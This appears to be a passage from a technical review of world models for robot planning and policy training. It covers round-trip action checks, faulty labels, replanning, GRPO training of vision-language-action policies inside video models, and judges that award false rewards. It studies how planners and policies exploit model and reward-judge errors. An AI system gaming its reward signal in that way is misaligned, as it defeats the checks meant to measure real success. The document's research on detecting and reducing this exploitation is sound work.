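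### Reading the actions back

A plan comes with something an image lacks, which is the list of actions that should produce the predicted future. Tian and colleagues use this in what they call the round-trip check. They train a small network to look at two consecutive states and work out which actions led from one to the other. When the planner considers a plan, this network reads the actions back from the predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty if they differ from the actions in the plan. (It is unrelated to Hansen and Wang's round-trip residual, despite the name.)

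Suppose a plan commands a total movement of ten units, but the predicted states look like those that follow a movement of five. This mismatch makes the penalty large.

The network estimates the sum of each block of five actions rather than each action, because the model predicts only the state at the end of the block. Moving one unit to the right five times usually leads to the same place as moving five units once and then waiting. On TwoRoom, a network could predict the sum from the states at the start and end of the block with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. For the individual actions, R² was −0.04, no better than guessing their average. An earlier method called ACID compares individual actions, so it penalises good plans for details that can't be inferred from those states.

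The mismatch and the new cost are

r = average over blocks of ‖sum read back − sum planned‖²

penalised cost = predicted cost + β × (σ_cost / σ_r) × r

σ_cost and σ_r are the standard deviations of the predicted cost and the mismatch among the 300 candidates. Their ratio puts both on the same scale. When β is 1, raising a plan's mismatch by one standard deviation penalises it as much as raising its predicted cost by one standard deviation. Tian and colleagues chose β from four values using about 50 separate problems for each task.

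The penalty has to be larger for a failing plan than for a working alternative, by enough to offset the model's error in ranking the two. It doesn't have to identify every failing plan. The next table gives success rates for CEM alone, CEM with individual actions compared, and CEM with the round-trip check.

| Method | Wall, one plan | Cube, one plan | TwoRoom, one plan | Wall, replanning | Cube, replanning | TwoRoom, replanning |
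|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Individual actions compared | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

On Wall, the check also cut the adversarial rate from 52 to 10 per cent. It did better than stopping the search at its best iteration, which gives a success rate of 0.56. With MPPI on JEPA-WM, the check raised success on Wall from 0.56 to 0.94. It takes little computing, since the extra network trains in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube and adds 0.2 and 3.1 per cent to planning time.

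When the adversarial rate was already low, the check did not significantly improve success and sometimes seemed to reduce it. Success fell from 0.67 to 0.52 for JEPA-WM on PushT, and from 1.00 to 0.92 for DINO-WM on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues advise against adding the check to such planners, so a developer should measure the adversarial rate first.

A longer search may also find plans that get around the check. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of iterations, success with the check dropped from 0.76 to 0.65 on Wall but hardly changed on Cube and TwoRoom. The method suits tasks in which actions add up. On Reacher, where the actions are forces on the joints, success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41.

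The check may also miss failed grasps. If the model correctly predicts how the arm moves but wrongly predicts that a slipping part moves with it, the actions inferred from that prediction could still match the plan, and the penalty would be small. The gain on Cube is encouraging, but nobody has tested the check on the spoiled grasps that reveal optimism bias.

### The faulty labels behind the worst result

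The high adversarial rate on Wall comes from an error in the released recordings. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the image, but its stored position changes by only one. The model learned both rates, so it underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent. In the failing plans, the planner exploits this by choosing actions that are too large. The model's validation error was normal, presumably because the validation recordings contain the same wrong positions.

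Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions and planned without the check. CEM's success rate rose to 0.82 and the adversarial rate fell to 5 per cent. The same fine-tuning on the faulty labels gave a success rate of only 0.42, so the extra training alone did not help much. The check achieves most of the improvement in success (0.76) without anyone having to find the fault.

They also tried an ensemble of five predictors on Wall, with a penalty for disagreement among them. This reached 0.61, which was clearly better than CEM alone. It was still clearly worse than the check, perhaps because all five predictors had learned from the same wrong positions.

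So 52 per cent is a poor guide to what happens with clean data. Four of the seven combinations with high adversarial rates are on Wall. But Tian and colleagues report no labelling fault in two other tasks, Reacher and Cube, which have rates of 47 and about 16 per cent.

### When the planner or the cost is to blame

A plan may fail because the planner missed a good plan that the model would have rated correctly, rather than because it exploited errors in the model. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimated how often the planner caused failures by changing the planner while keeping the world model, the cost function and the number of imagined rollouts the same.

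CEM normally draws each of the five actions in a block separately. Their random variations mostly cancel, so the average movement over a block has a standard deviation of only 0.45, compared with 0.89 in the PushT training data. As a result, the planner tries movements that are too small. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action per block and repeated it five times. Across three world models and three tasks, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 55 per cent of the original failures were avoidable with the same model.

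This figure includes both plans that the original planner missed and plans that it chose because the model overrated them, so it is weak evidence of how common exploitation is. A smaller experiment on 24 PushT tasks separates the two cases better. Yin and colleagues gave the repeated actions to CEM, which carries out the average of its best plans, and to a planner called NG, which carries out the single plan with the lowest predicted cost.

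| Planner, with repeated actions | Tasks solved | Median predicted cost | Median cost reached | Movements outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM (average of the best plans) | 21 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.7% |
| NG (single best plan) | 6 | 0.132 | 0.535 | 35.4% |

For NG, the actual cost was four times the predicted cost. The planners differ in other ways too, but this result is what one would expect when plans are chosen by predicted cost. The plan with the lowest predicted cost is the one most likely to rank first because of an error, and averaging 30 plans smooths out some of their separate errors. It can't smooth out an error that all 30 share, which is why CEM still failed on Wall.

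The cost formula can also be wrong. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a reproduction of LeWM on TwoRoom and found that the model's predictions stayed good for 75 steps, three times the planner's horizon. But the distance between features, which the planner used as its cost, was a poor measure of the distance to the goal. Beyond about 120 units from the goal, the feature distance shrank as the real distance grew, so the planner could lower its cost by moving away. Replacing only the cost raised success on distant goals from 26 to 98 per cent.

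Tian and colleagues used the same cost formula to score the predicted and real endings, so a bad formula cannot explain the widening gap on Wall. Still, the possibility of a bad formula is a reason to check it before retraining a world model.

### Replanning as a partial remedy

In model predictive control, a robot carries out only part of each plan before planning again. Each new plan starts from the robot's actual state, so prediction errors from the old plan do not carry over.

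Replanning repairs many failures. In 600 episodes of Wall and PointMaze, Yin and colleagues found that the ordinary CEM planner's failures fell from 179 after one round of planning to 33 after three. Replanning helped much less on PushT, where failures with one of the models fell only from 23 to 19 in 150 episodes. This may be because an agent that has walked the wrong way can walk back, while a badly pushed block can end up in a position that is harder to correct.

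Tian and colleagues' replanning results differ between tasks in a similar way. On Wall, CEM's first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second plan raised this to 88%. The released protocol for Wall also stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans start to get worse, so its users would have seen little of the decline. On Cube, a second plan raised success only from 64% to 70%, and adding the check raised it to 81%.

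On a real machine, each new search takes time, and replanning can't undo some mistakes, such as dropping a glass jar. A planner that replans can also have a high success rate even if many of its individual plans are bad, so the success rate can hide this problem.

### Retraining the model on difficult actions

Another approach is to repair the model where the planner goes wrong. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. Its planner starts with one random plan instead of sampling hundreds. It computes how changing each action would affect the plan's predicted score, then adjusts all the actions slightly to improve that score, typically repeating this 100 times. This takes less than a tenth of CEM's time, but small irregularities in the model can easily mislead the planner.

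Online world modelling uses the planner's own mistakes to retrain the world model. The planner makes a plan, the simulator carries it out, and the actions and their actual results go into the model's training data. In principle, this adds data for exactly the situations that the planner visits.

Adversarial world modelling needs no simulator. For every recorded step, it looks for a small change to the state and the action that makes the model's prediction as wrong as possible, and then trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway:

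minimise over the model: the largest value of ‖model(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

Here z is the present state, a the action and z′ the recorded next state, while δ_z and δ_a are small changes to the state and action, kept within fixed limits. Finding the worst change exactly would be slow, so Parthasarathy and colleagues approximate it with one step in the direction that increases the error fastest. The limits have to be tight because planning got much worse with large changes to the state. Large changes to the action would also teach the model that different actions have the same result, the fault that lets a model predict success whatever the robot does.

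The table gives success rates in per cent over 50 trials per task, all with replanning.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online training | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

Adversarial training enabled the fast planner to match or beat CEM. Online training helped on only one of three tasks, and Parthasarathy and colleagues now call it ineffective for this planner. Adversarial training also narrowed the gap between the model's predictions and the simulator, while online training did not. They conclude that missing data is not necessarily the cause of the gap and that the shape of the cost function matters more. Adversarial training makes the cost function change more smoothly as the actions change, so the planner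 is less likely to get stuck in a small dip that exists only in the model.

That conclusion may be too strong. Online training made only one pass through the new data, which on PointMaze was just 500 trajectories. On Wall, Tian and colleagues got a large improvement simply by correcting the data, although they used a different planner and were removing a contradiction in the data rather than filling a gap.

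The benefit of adversarial training also depends on whether the robot replans. In the paper's first version, adversarial training raised the CEM planner's success rate on the Wall task from 82 to 94 per cent with replanning, but lowered it from 74 to 30 per cent without. A developer who tested the model only with replanning would have missed this drop and concluded that the new model was better.

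### Planning on physical arms

None of the planning experiments so far in this section used a physical robot, and several of the tasks amount to moving a dot around an image. Experiments with real robot arms have measured how often planning succeeds, but not how often a longer search makes the plan worse.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used CEM to control Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. They trained their world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings of Franka arms, including failed attempts. These are the average success rates from ten trials per task in each laboratory.

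| Task | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 65% | 25% |
| Move while holding the object | 75% | 75% |
| Pick up and place | 80% | 65% |

The arm also reached every target position in a simpler test without objects. For pick-and-place, people supplied two intermediate images as well as the final one, and they had tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

The settings limit how much the planner can exploit the model's errors. It looks only one action ahead, stops after 10 iterations and plans again after every action. No single action may move the gripper more than about 13 centimetres, because larger movements are rare in the training data. For one sideways movement reported by Assran and colleagues, the model gave its best score to about half the correct distance, but an arm that replans can make the rest of the movement in later steps.

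Planning this cautiously requires 8,000 imagined candidates and 16 seconds of computing per action. The 18 actions of a pick-and-place task therefore take nearly five minutes to plan. When Assran and colleagues used Cosmos, a video world model, each action took four minutes even with a tenth as many candidates, and the arm never managed to pick up and place an object.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained much larger models of this kind, with up to 8 billion parameters, on recordings from 12 types of robot. On a real Franka arm, given one goal image and no intermediate images, the largest model succeeded in 67 per cent of grasps, 50 per cent of lifts and 27 per cent of pick-and-place attempts. Planning took several seconds on multiple graphics processors. π0.5, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into actions, succeeded in 53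 per cent of pick-and-place attempts but never completed a lift. The two systems were trained differently, however, and π0.5 received text instead of a goal image.

Larger models planned better, and in simulation their planning success closely followed their average prediction error. This is evidence that, despite the warnings about average error, it is a useful guide to which model will plan better when models differ greatly in accuracy. Average error was a less useful guide on a task in which the arm had to go around an obstacle, where a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. The pattern returned after Zholus and colleagues trained the models on ten steps of their own predictions instead of two, and on sharper images.

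Neither team carried out the plan from each iteration, so there is no adversarial rate for a physical arm. Some of the failed grasps may have come from exploitation, and others from a blurred view of the gripper or a goal image that was hard to match. Measuring the rate as Tian and colleagues did, with 50 problems and 30 iterations, would take 1,500 physical trials, each from the same starting position. Testing only the plans from iterations 5, 10 and 30 would take 150 trials, which a laboratory could run in a few days.

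## Training robot arms inside a video model

A robot that plans has to search before every movement. If a developer instead trains a policy inside the world model, the search happens during training and the finished policy acts without one. But training can involve tens of thousands of imagined rollouts, far more searching than in a single planning run. Training also changes the policy's parameters, so any trick that works only in the model becomes part of how the robot behaves.

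Most of the policies in this section are vision-language-action policies (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They first learn to imitate human demonstrations, and developers then use the video model to improve them.

### How the training loop works

Each rollout starts from a real image and an instruction, such as "put the eggplant into the blue sink".

1. The policy receives the image and outputs a short block of actions.
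2. The video model generates the frames that should follow.
3. The policy receives the last of these frames and outputs the next block, and so on until the rollout reaches a fixed length.
4. A judge, usually another neural network, scores the video 1 for success or 0 for failure. (Its own errors are the subject of the next section.)
5. After several rollouts from the same image, a learning algorithm makes the actions in the better rollouts more likely.

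The usual algorithm for the last step is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training language models. It compares each rollout with the others from the same starting image:

advantage of rollout k = (rₖ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here rₖ is the rollout's score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every action in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

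If two of eight rollouts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each success gets an advantage of 1.62 and each failure gets −0.54. If only one succeeds, its advantage rises to 2.47. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, which is a risk when the policy is still weak. If the only success happened in the video model but would not happen on a real robot, the policy learns most from an action sequence that fails in practice.

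If all eight rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an early use of this loop with VLAs, discards such groups and generates new ones. The policy therefore learns nothing from a model that predicts success whatever the robot does. Such a model wastes computing, but it does less harm than one that predicts success for some failing actions and not for others.

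GRPO also limits how much each update can change the policy. For every action, it increases

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) × A)

A is the advantage, and ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. The clip function keeps ρ between two limits, which vary between systems. With the limits used here, raising a successful action's probability by more than 28 per cent brings no further benefit in that update. Many small updates can still move the policy far from its starting point, and Zhu and colleagues leave out the term that some versions of GRPO use to prevent this.

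GRPO has no value network, unlike the methods that Sims and colleagues tested. It scores the outcome of a finished rollout, so the exploding value estimates they found at the end of short rollouts can't occur. But this requires the video model to stay accurate until the judge can tell whether the task succeeded.

### Training without an uncertainty penalty

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA this way in *World-Gymnast*, without penalizing doubtful predictions. Their video model, WorldGym, has about 600 million parameters and had learned from a large public collection of robot recordings. The judge was GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that reads images and text. Rollouts lasted up to 40 steps, in blocks of five actions, and training took one to two days on four graphics processors.

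They compared the policy trained in the video model with one trained in SIMPLER, a conventional physics simulator with hand-built copies of the robot and its surroundings. Both policies started from the same imitation-trained VLA. They tested both on real WidowX arms at a public test site, with 50 trials per task for the policy trained in the video model.

| Task on the real robot | Imitation only | Trained in SIMPLER | Trained in the video model |
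|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10% | 34 ± 7% | 58 ± 4% |
| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6% | 74 ± 5% | 62 ± 6% |
| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4 ± 4% | 32 ± 10% | 72 ± 10% |
| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8 ± 4% | 40 ± 10% | 78 ± 2% |

This is good evidence that such training can work despite exploitation. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the model, its real success rate should have stayed the same or fallen, as the Doom agent's did. Instead, the average over the four tasks rose from 28.5 to 67.5 per cent, and the rate didn't fall on any task. The four test tasks weren't in the training set, but several training tasks involved picking up an eggplant, which may be why the gains were largest with eggplants.

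The comparison with SIMPLER is less clear because the two policies learned from different rewards as well as different simulations. In SIMPLER, the starting policy hardly ever finished a task, so rewarding only complete successes gave almost no signal. Sharma and colleagues therefore gave partial credit at every step for grasping and lifting. The policy trained in SIMPLER also had an advantage, since its training included copies of the four test tasks.

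How can training work in a model that often predicts success for failing actions? Suppose the model shows success for a share a of the action sequences that would really succeed, and for a share b of those that would really fail. A policy with a true success rate p then has an imagined success rate of

b + (a − b) × p

Suppose a video model shows success for 90 per cent of the attempts that would really succeed and 40 per cent of those that would really fail. A policy with a real success rate of 30 per cent then appears to succeed 55 per cent of the time, and one with a real rate of 60 per cent appears to succeed 70 per cent of the time. The model overrates both policies and halves the gap between them, but it still ranks the better one first, so the training signal is weaker but points in the right direction. Training leads a policy to exploit the model's errors only when the model shows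 false success much more often for some failing actions than for others, and the search runs long enough to find those actions.

World-Gymnast's short rollouts and brief training gave the policy limited room to exploit the video model's errors. The results don't establish what would happen with ten times as many updates. Sharma and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit hallucinated physics and needs rigorous checks before any safety-critical use.

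The researchers also tried training on only the opening image of each of the four test scenes. Success at closing the drawer rose from 62 to 100 per cent, but performance on the other tasks generally fell. In another experiment, they recorded about 100 real attempts per task, retrained the video model on them and continued training the policy. The policy then closed the drawer in 95 per cent of trials.

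### Imagined success that runs ahead of true success

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats hallucination as the main obstacle to this kind of training. Its system uses a larger video model, built on the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2, and two measures meant to stop the policy from learning from false successes.

The first is to start some rollouts mid-task, near the moment when the policy usually fails. The video model normally receives five copies of the opening image. For these keyframe starts, it receives one copy, to fix the layout of the scene, followed by four recorded frames from just before the critical moment. The engineers choose one such moment per task.

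Lobel and Parr's calculation suggests why this might help. If the model misplaces one per cent of probability at each step of a 150-step task, starting at step 100 rather than at the beginning raises the guaranteed overlap between imagined and real outcomes from 22 to 61 per cent. Unlike Janner and colleagues' short rollouts, these rollouts can continue to the end of the task.

The second measure is to retrain the video model as the policy changes. Jiang and colleagues call this PACE, for policy-aligned co-evolution. They train the model on 1,500 recordings of the starting policy and improve the policy inside it. Then they record 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, retrain the model on these as well, and continue improving the policy inside the retrained model. They retrain the model only once, so nobody has to supervise a robot throughout training.

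The training curves come close to showing the policy exploiting the video model's errors during training. Before the video model is retrained, success in it can keep rising while success in the LIBERO simulator, which the paper calls the real environment, lags behind. The two curves agree better once the retrained model is in use. Part of the earlier gap may arise because some imagined rollouts begin halfway through the task and the tests do not. But the starting points presumably stayed the same after retraining, so they can't easily explain why the curves moved closer together.

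The policy was improving even before the retraining. Jiang and colleagues tested variants of the system on two LIBERO suites, starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task.

| Training | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.6% | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Model trained on 1,500 recordings of the old policy | 75.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| Model trained on 2,500 recordings of the old policy | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
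| PACE, without keyframe starts | 81.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| PACE and keyframe starts | 84.2% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

The total gain was 32.5 points, of which 25.8 came without PACE. Adding 1,000 recordings of the old policy increased the gain by 1.7 points, while adding the same number from the improved policy increased it by 6.7. Recording the improved policy instead of the old one therefore added 5 points. Keyframe starts added 2.8 points.

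Every single-suite score is a multiple of 0.2 per cent, which suggests 500 trials per suite. If so, a difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The 5-point difference is then probably real, but the 1.7-point and 2.8-point differences could be due to chance. A second training run might change any of the three.

Some of the 5 points may come from a better model overall, rather than from preventing exploitation. The new recordings show the model what happens when the improved policy acts, which is where a fixed model would have gone wrong, but they also contain more successes. The starting policy completed only 36 per cent of the Object tasks, so a model trained on little else had fewer examples of good grasps to learn from.

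In another comparison, by Jiang and colleagues, having too few attempts to learn from held policies back more than errors in the video model did. Each method got 2,500 recorded attempts per suite across all four LIBERO suites. Using them for GRPO directly in the simulator, where there are no model errors, raised average success from 40.5 to only 44.6 per cent. Using them to train a video model and then practising in it gave 50.9 per cent with WMPO and 69.5 per cent with WoVR.

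The exception was the suite of long tasks, where WMPO did not improve the policy (13.8 per cent before and after), while WoVR reached 35.8 per cent.

### WoVR and WMPO on physical arms

Jiang and colleagues then tested both methods on a Franka arm and on the AgileX Piper, a six-jointed arm with less precise control. Each entry in the table is the number of successes in 30 trials.

| Robot and task | Imitation only | WMPO | WoVR |
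|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, put a banana on a plate | 11 | 17 | 26 |
| Franka, put bread in a toaster | 21 | 23 | 27 |
| Franka, open a drawer | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| Piper, fold a towel | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Piper, put a cube in a box | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Piper, put a tomato in a box and close the lid | 4 | 6 | 10 |

On the Franka, the average success rate was 51 per cent with imitation, 64 per cent with WMPO and 80 per cent with WoVR. On the Piper, the rates were 16, 19 and 29 per cent, in the same order. The Franka result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between WoVR and WMPO on the Piper could be, as it is only nine successes in 90 trials.

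WMPO is the more useful case for judging how much harm exploitation does, because it doesn't use keyframe starts and, in this comparison, its video model wasn't retrained. It still did no worse than imitation on any of the six tasks. WoVR's advantage over WMPO can't be attributed to less exploitation, because WoVR also uses a video model that is about four times as large and makes more accurate predictions. In LIBERO, WoVR's generated videos were closer to the recordings by every measure the team used.

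The method also worked with a different VLA, π0.5. Training it in the video model raised its average success rate on the Piper from 34 to 57 per cent. Folding the towel remained the hardest task, with a success rate of 30 per cent.

### The same policy trained in two models

Measuring what a better model contributes requires changing only the model. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came close by training copies of one policy in two versions of a video model, with the same judge and the same number of updates.

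The first version, called unaligned, was trained in the usual way to reduce errors in the predicted images. This training gives little weight to the small patch that shows the grasp. The aligned version was trained further against a critic, a network that compares the model's predictions with recordings of the same actions. The critic uses features from V-JEPA 2's image encoder instead of pixels, and it scores four consecutive blocks of frames together. If the gripper misses a part but the video shows the part rising a second later, the critic can detect the mismatch.

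The experiments used a two-armed AgileX robot. Its policy was a world action model, which predicts future video and robot actions together. Both video models learned from the same 80 recorded attempts per task. Each result is the number of successes in 50 physical trials.

| Task | Imitation only | Trained in the unaligned model | Trained in the aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand a bottle upright | 17 | 21 | 25 |
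| Put a pen in a container | 13 | 20 | 30 |
| Stack three cups | 17 | 19 | 24 |
| Insert a test tube into a rack | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| Average success | 31% | 39% | 51% |

Improving the model added 12 points, which is statistically significant (p = 0.016). Training in the unaligned model added 8 points, which could be due to chance, although all four tasks improved.

The unaligned model overestimated how often policies succeed. In simulation, Liu and colleagues moved a bowl to positions outside the model's training range and ran an unchanged policy 25 times. The policy failed every time, but the unaligned model predicted success in 36 per cent of these cases and the aligned model in 4 per cent. In other tests, the unaligned model overestimated weak policies the most, which made the differences between policies look smaller. The formula above predicts the same pattern when b is well above zero.

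Alignment may have helped in two ways. If the aligned model predicts ordinary behaviour more accurately, the policy gets more accurate scores from the first update. If the model instead has fewer errors that a policy can learn to exploit, its advantage should grow during training. A simulator test by Liu and colleagues helps to tell these apart. They took 512 rollouts from each model at three points in training, replayed the actions in the simulator and checked whether the imagined scores were right. Their measure of agreement gives successes and failures equal weight, and 100 is a perfect score.

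| Round of policy training | Unaligned model | Aligned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4 | 70.0 | 6.6 |
| 25 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 80.3 | 86.2 | 5.8 |

The aligned model was ahead before training began and its lead did not grow, which suggests that it was a better model rather than that the policy exploited it less. Agreement also rose in both models, but it should have fallen if the policy had been moving towards actions that the models mispredict.

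But this evidence comes from one task and one training run, and the measure doesn't separate false successes from false failures. A model could make fewer errors overall, but if most of the remaining ones were false successes, imagined success could still exceed true success, as it did in WoVR. Fifty rounds may also be too few for the policy to find the model's worst errors. The video model stayed fixed throughout, and Liu and colleagues say that a policy that keeps changing may reach situations the model's training didn't cover.

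They also trained the policy in partly aligned versions of the model. The ranking score is the probability that the model and judge rate a successful action sequence above a failing one. The last two columns give the policy's success in the simulator on two bowl-placing tasks, with 50 trials each.

| Video model | Ranking score | Bowl beside a ramekin | Bowl in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | – | 42% | 74% |
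| Unaligned | 0.712 | 72% | 74% |
| Further training on its own predictions, without a critic | 0.791 | 74% | 76% |
| Critic scores each block separately | 0.816 | 80% | 86% |
| Critic scores four blocks together | 0.849 | 88% | 100% |

Policies were better when the video model's ranking was better, but the gains were not proportional. The first improvement in the model's ranking score, from 0.712 to 0.791, hardly changed the policy, while the last, from 0.816 to 0.849, added 8 and 14 points on the two tasks. To find out whether a new video model is worth using, a developer therefore has to train a policy in it and test that policy outside the model. These results come from single training runs, but two more runs for the unaligned and fully aligned models gave similar results. On the first task, policies averaged 73 per cent with the unaligned model and 88 per cent with the fully aligned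 one. On the second, the averages were 77 and 97 per cent.

### Better models, shorter rollouts and more practice

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends WoVR to policies that use three cameras. It also compares video models while keeping the policy, judge and training settings the same. The tasks come from RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, and the table includes results from training in the simulator itself.

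| Where the policy practised | Adjust a bottle | Press a bell |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (imitation only) | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| Ctrl-World, an earlier video model | 76.6% | 78.5% |
| WoVR's model, adapted to three cameras | 83.2% | 90.6% |
| WoVR+'s model | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| The simulator, with the same number of real attempts | 68.8% | 79.3% |
| The simulator, with unlimited attempts | 94.5% | 98.8% |

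The last row shows roughly what a perfect model would achieve. All errors combined, including any exploitation, lower performance by only about three to five points with the best video model and by about 18 to 20 points with Ctrl-World. These are short tasks with plenty of training data, so the gap is probably wider on harder tasks.

Part of WoVR+'s success comes from how the policy explores. GRPO needs rollouts that differ, so the program adds random noise to the actions. Separate noise for every action makes the arm jitter, which degrades the video model's predictions. Zhou and colleagues instead add the same noise to a whole block of actions, so the arm takes a slightly different but smooth path. After 50 updates, the success rate on the bottle task was 92 per cent with shared noise, compared with 74 per cent with separate noise.

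One policy was trained on six tasks for a physical two-armed robot, including folding a towel and putting flowers in a vase. The video model was trained on 720 real attempts, and the policy was then trained on about 25,600 attempts simulated by the video model. Average success over 20 trials per task rose from 39.2 to 55.8 per cent, and every task improved.

Their longest task was packing a phone, which takes about 70 seconds. The robot has to position the box, insert the phone, turn the lid over and pass it to the other hand, and close the box. When the video model generated the whole task from the beginning, it increasingly overestimated how often the later stages succeeded. When it started each stage from recorded frames, its estimates were much more accurate. This supports WoVR's reason for starting rollouts near critical moments.

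But shorter rollouts alone did not make a better policy. Zhou and colleagues tested each of these ways of training in 20 physical trials.

| How imagined rollouts started | Phones packed |
|---|---|
| No training in the model | 30% |
| From the beginning of the task | 50% |
| From the beginning, with a reward for each stage | 55% |
| From a keyframe near the end, a simplified form of WoVR's method | 50% |
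| From all four stages, in proportion to how often the policy reached each | 20% |
| From all four stages equally often | 75% |

The runs in the last two rows used the same video model, the same judges and equally short rollouts, and differed only in how often the policy practised each stage. The robot closed the box in 15 of the 16 trials that reached that stage when the policy had practised all stages equally, but in only 4 of 18 when it had practised each stage in proportion to how often it reached it.

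Starting a rollout late in the task leaves the video model less time to go wrong and gives the policy more practice at steps it seldom reaches. Either effect could explain WoVR's gain of 2.8 points from keyframe starts. The difference between 75 and 50 per cent in the phone task is only five trials in 20 and could be luck, but the difference in closing the box is much too large for that.

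## When the judge of success is fooled

A policy that trains in a video model earns a reward when the judge (the reward model) classifies the predicted video as a success. The policy can therefore learn to exploit errors in the video or in the judge's classification of it.

Suppose a policy has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but opens the upper one. The table shows when this failed attempt earns a reward.

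| | Judge reads the video correctly | Judge misreads the video |
|---|---|---|
| Video correctly shows the failure | No reward | False reward |
| Video wrongly shows success | False reward | No reward |

Optimism bias produces the false reward at the lower left. At the upper right, the world model correctly predicts that the upper drawer slides open, but the judge still accepts the video as a success. Even a perfect world model would not prevent that false reward.

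Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the two errors separately in *VLAW*. They trained policies for a real Franka arm on five tasks, such as scooping peanuts into a bowl, and used Ctrl-World as the video model. After extra training on expert demonstrations alone, the model showed success in 11 of 20 clips where the real robot had failed. Adding the policy's own attempts to the training data cut this to 1 of 20. The judge, a vision-language model, accepted 8 of 18 failures and 15 of 22 successes when asked for a plain yes or no.

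If the judge makes errors at the same rates on imagined videos, the share of failing attempts that earn a reward is

false rewards = b × c + (1 − b) × d

Here b is the share of failing attempts that the video shows succeeding, c is the share of successful-looking videos that the judge accepts, and d is the share of failing-looking videos it accepts. In Guo and colleagues' figures, c is 0.68 and d is 0.44. With these values, repairing the video model lowers false rewards only from 58 to 46 per cent, compared with a fall from 55 to 5 per cent with a perfect judge.

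Guo and colleagues therefore accepted a video only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this greatly reduced false positives. After two rounds of training, average success on the real arm rose from 46 to 87 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for training on real successes alone. So an imperfect judge can still be useful, at least when the policy only imitates the accepted videos and the search is short.

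The two errors can also be hard to tell apart. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), the world model itself outputs the reward. The policy at first learned to move in front of a cube instead of grasping it properly. Adding data to the world model's training set corrected this.

### Rising rewards without a single success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary simulator, so the images always showed what the robot had really done and any false reward came from the judge. In their Assemble-Nut experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. After every step, the judge, a general vision-language model called Qwen3-VL-8B, received images of the attempt so far and returned 1 for success or 0 for failure. The policy started from demonstrations and then learned from these rewards. Across five training runs, the rewards rose but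 the policy never completed the task.

The judge often reported success as soon as the arm had picked up the nut. On clips cut from three demonstrations, it accepted 5.3 per cent of the clips showing an unfinished task and only 0.6 per cent of those showing a finished one. Because an episode lasts up to 100 steps, even a policy that moves like the demonstrations would collect about five false rewards per episode, and training favours behaviour that collects more.

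Gumbsch and colleagues tried to repair the judge by rewriting its instruction. A second vision-language model looks at a demonstration and at some of the judge's mistakes, and proposes a new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it improves this score:

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The small weight reflects a view that false successes do more harm than missed ones. After 100 rounds in each of ten runs, the best instruction for Assemble-Nut described the nut as a grey circular object and required it to be fully seated on the peg.

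| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before and after | Finished clips accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| PickPlace-Can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

The new instruction only partly fixes the judge for Assemble-Nut, because the judge still misses 85 per cent of successes. The instruction scores about 1.001 on the formula, almost the same as the 1.000 a judge would get by always answering "no". The rates also come from the same three demonstrations that guided the rewriting.

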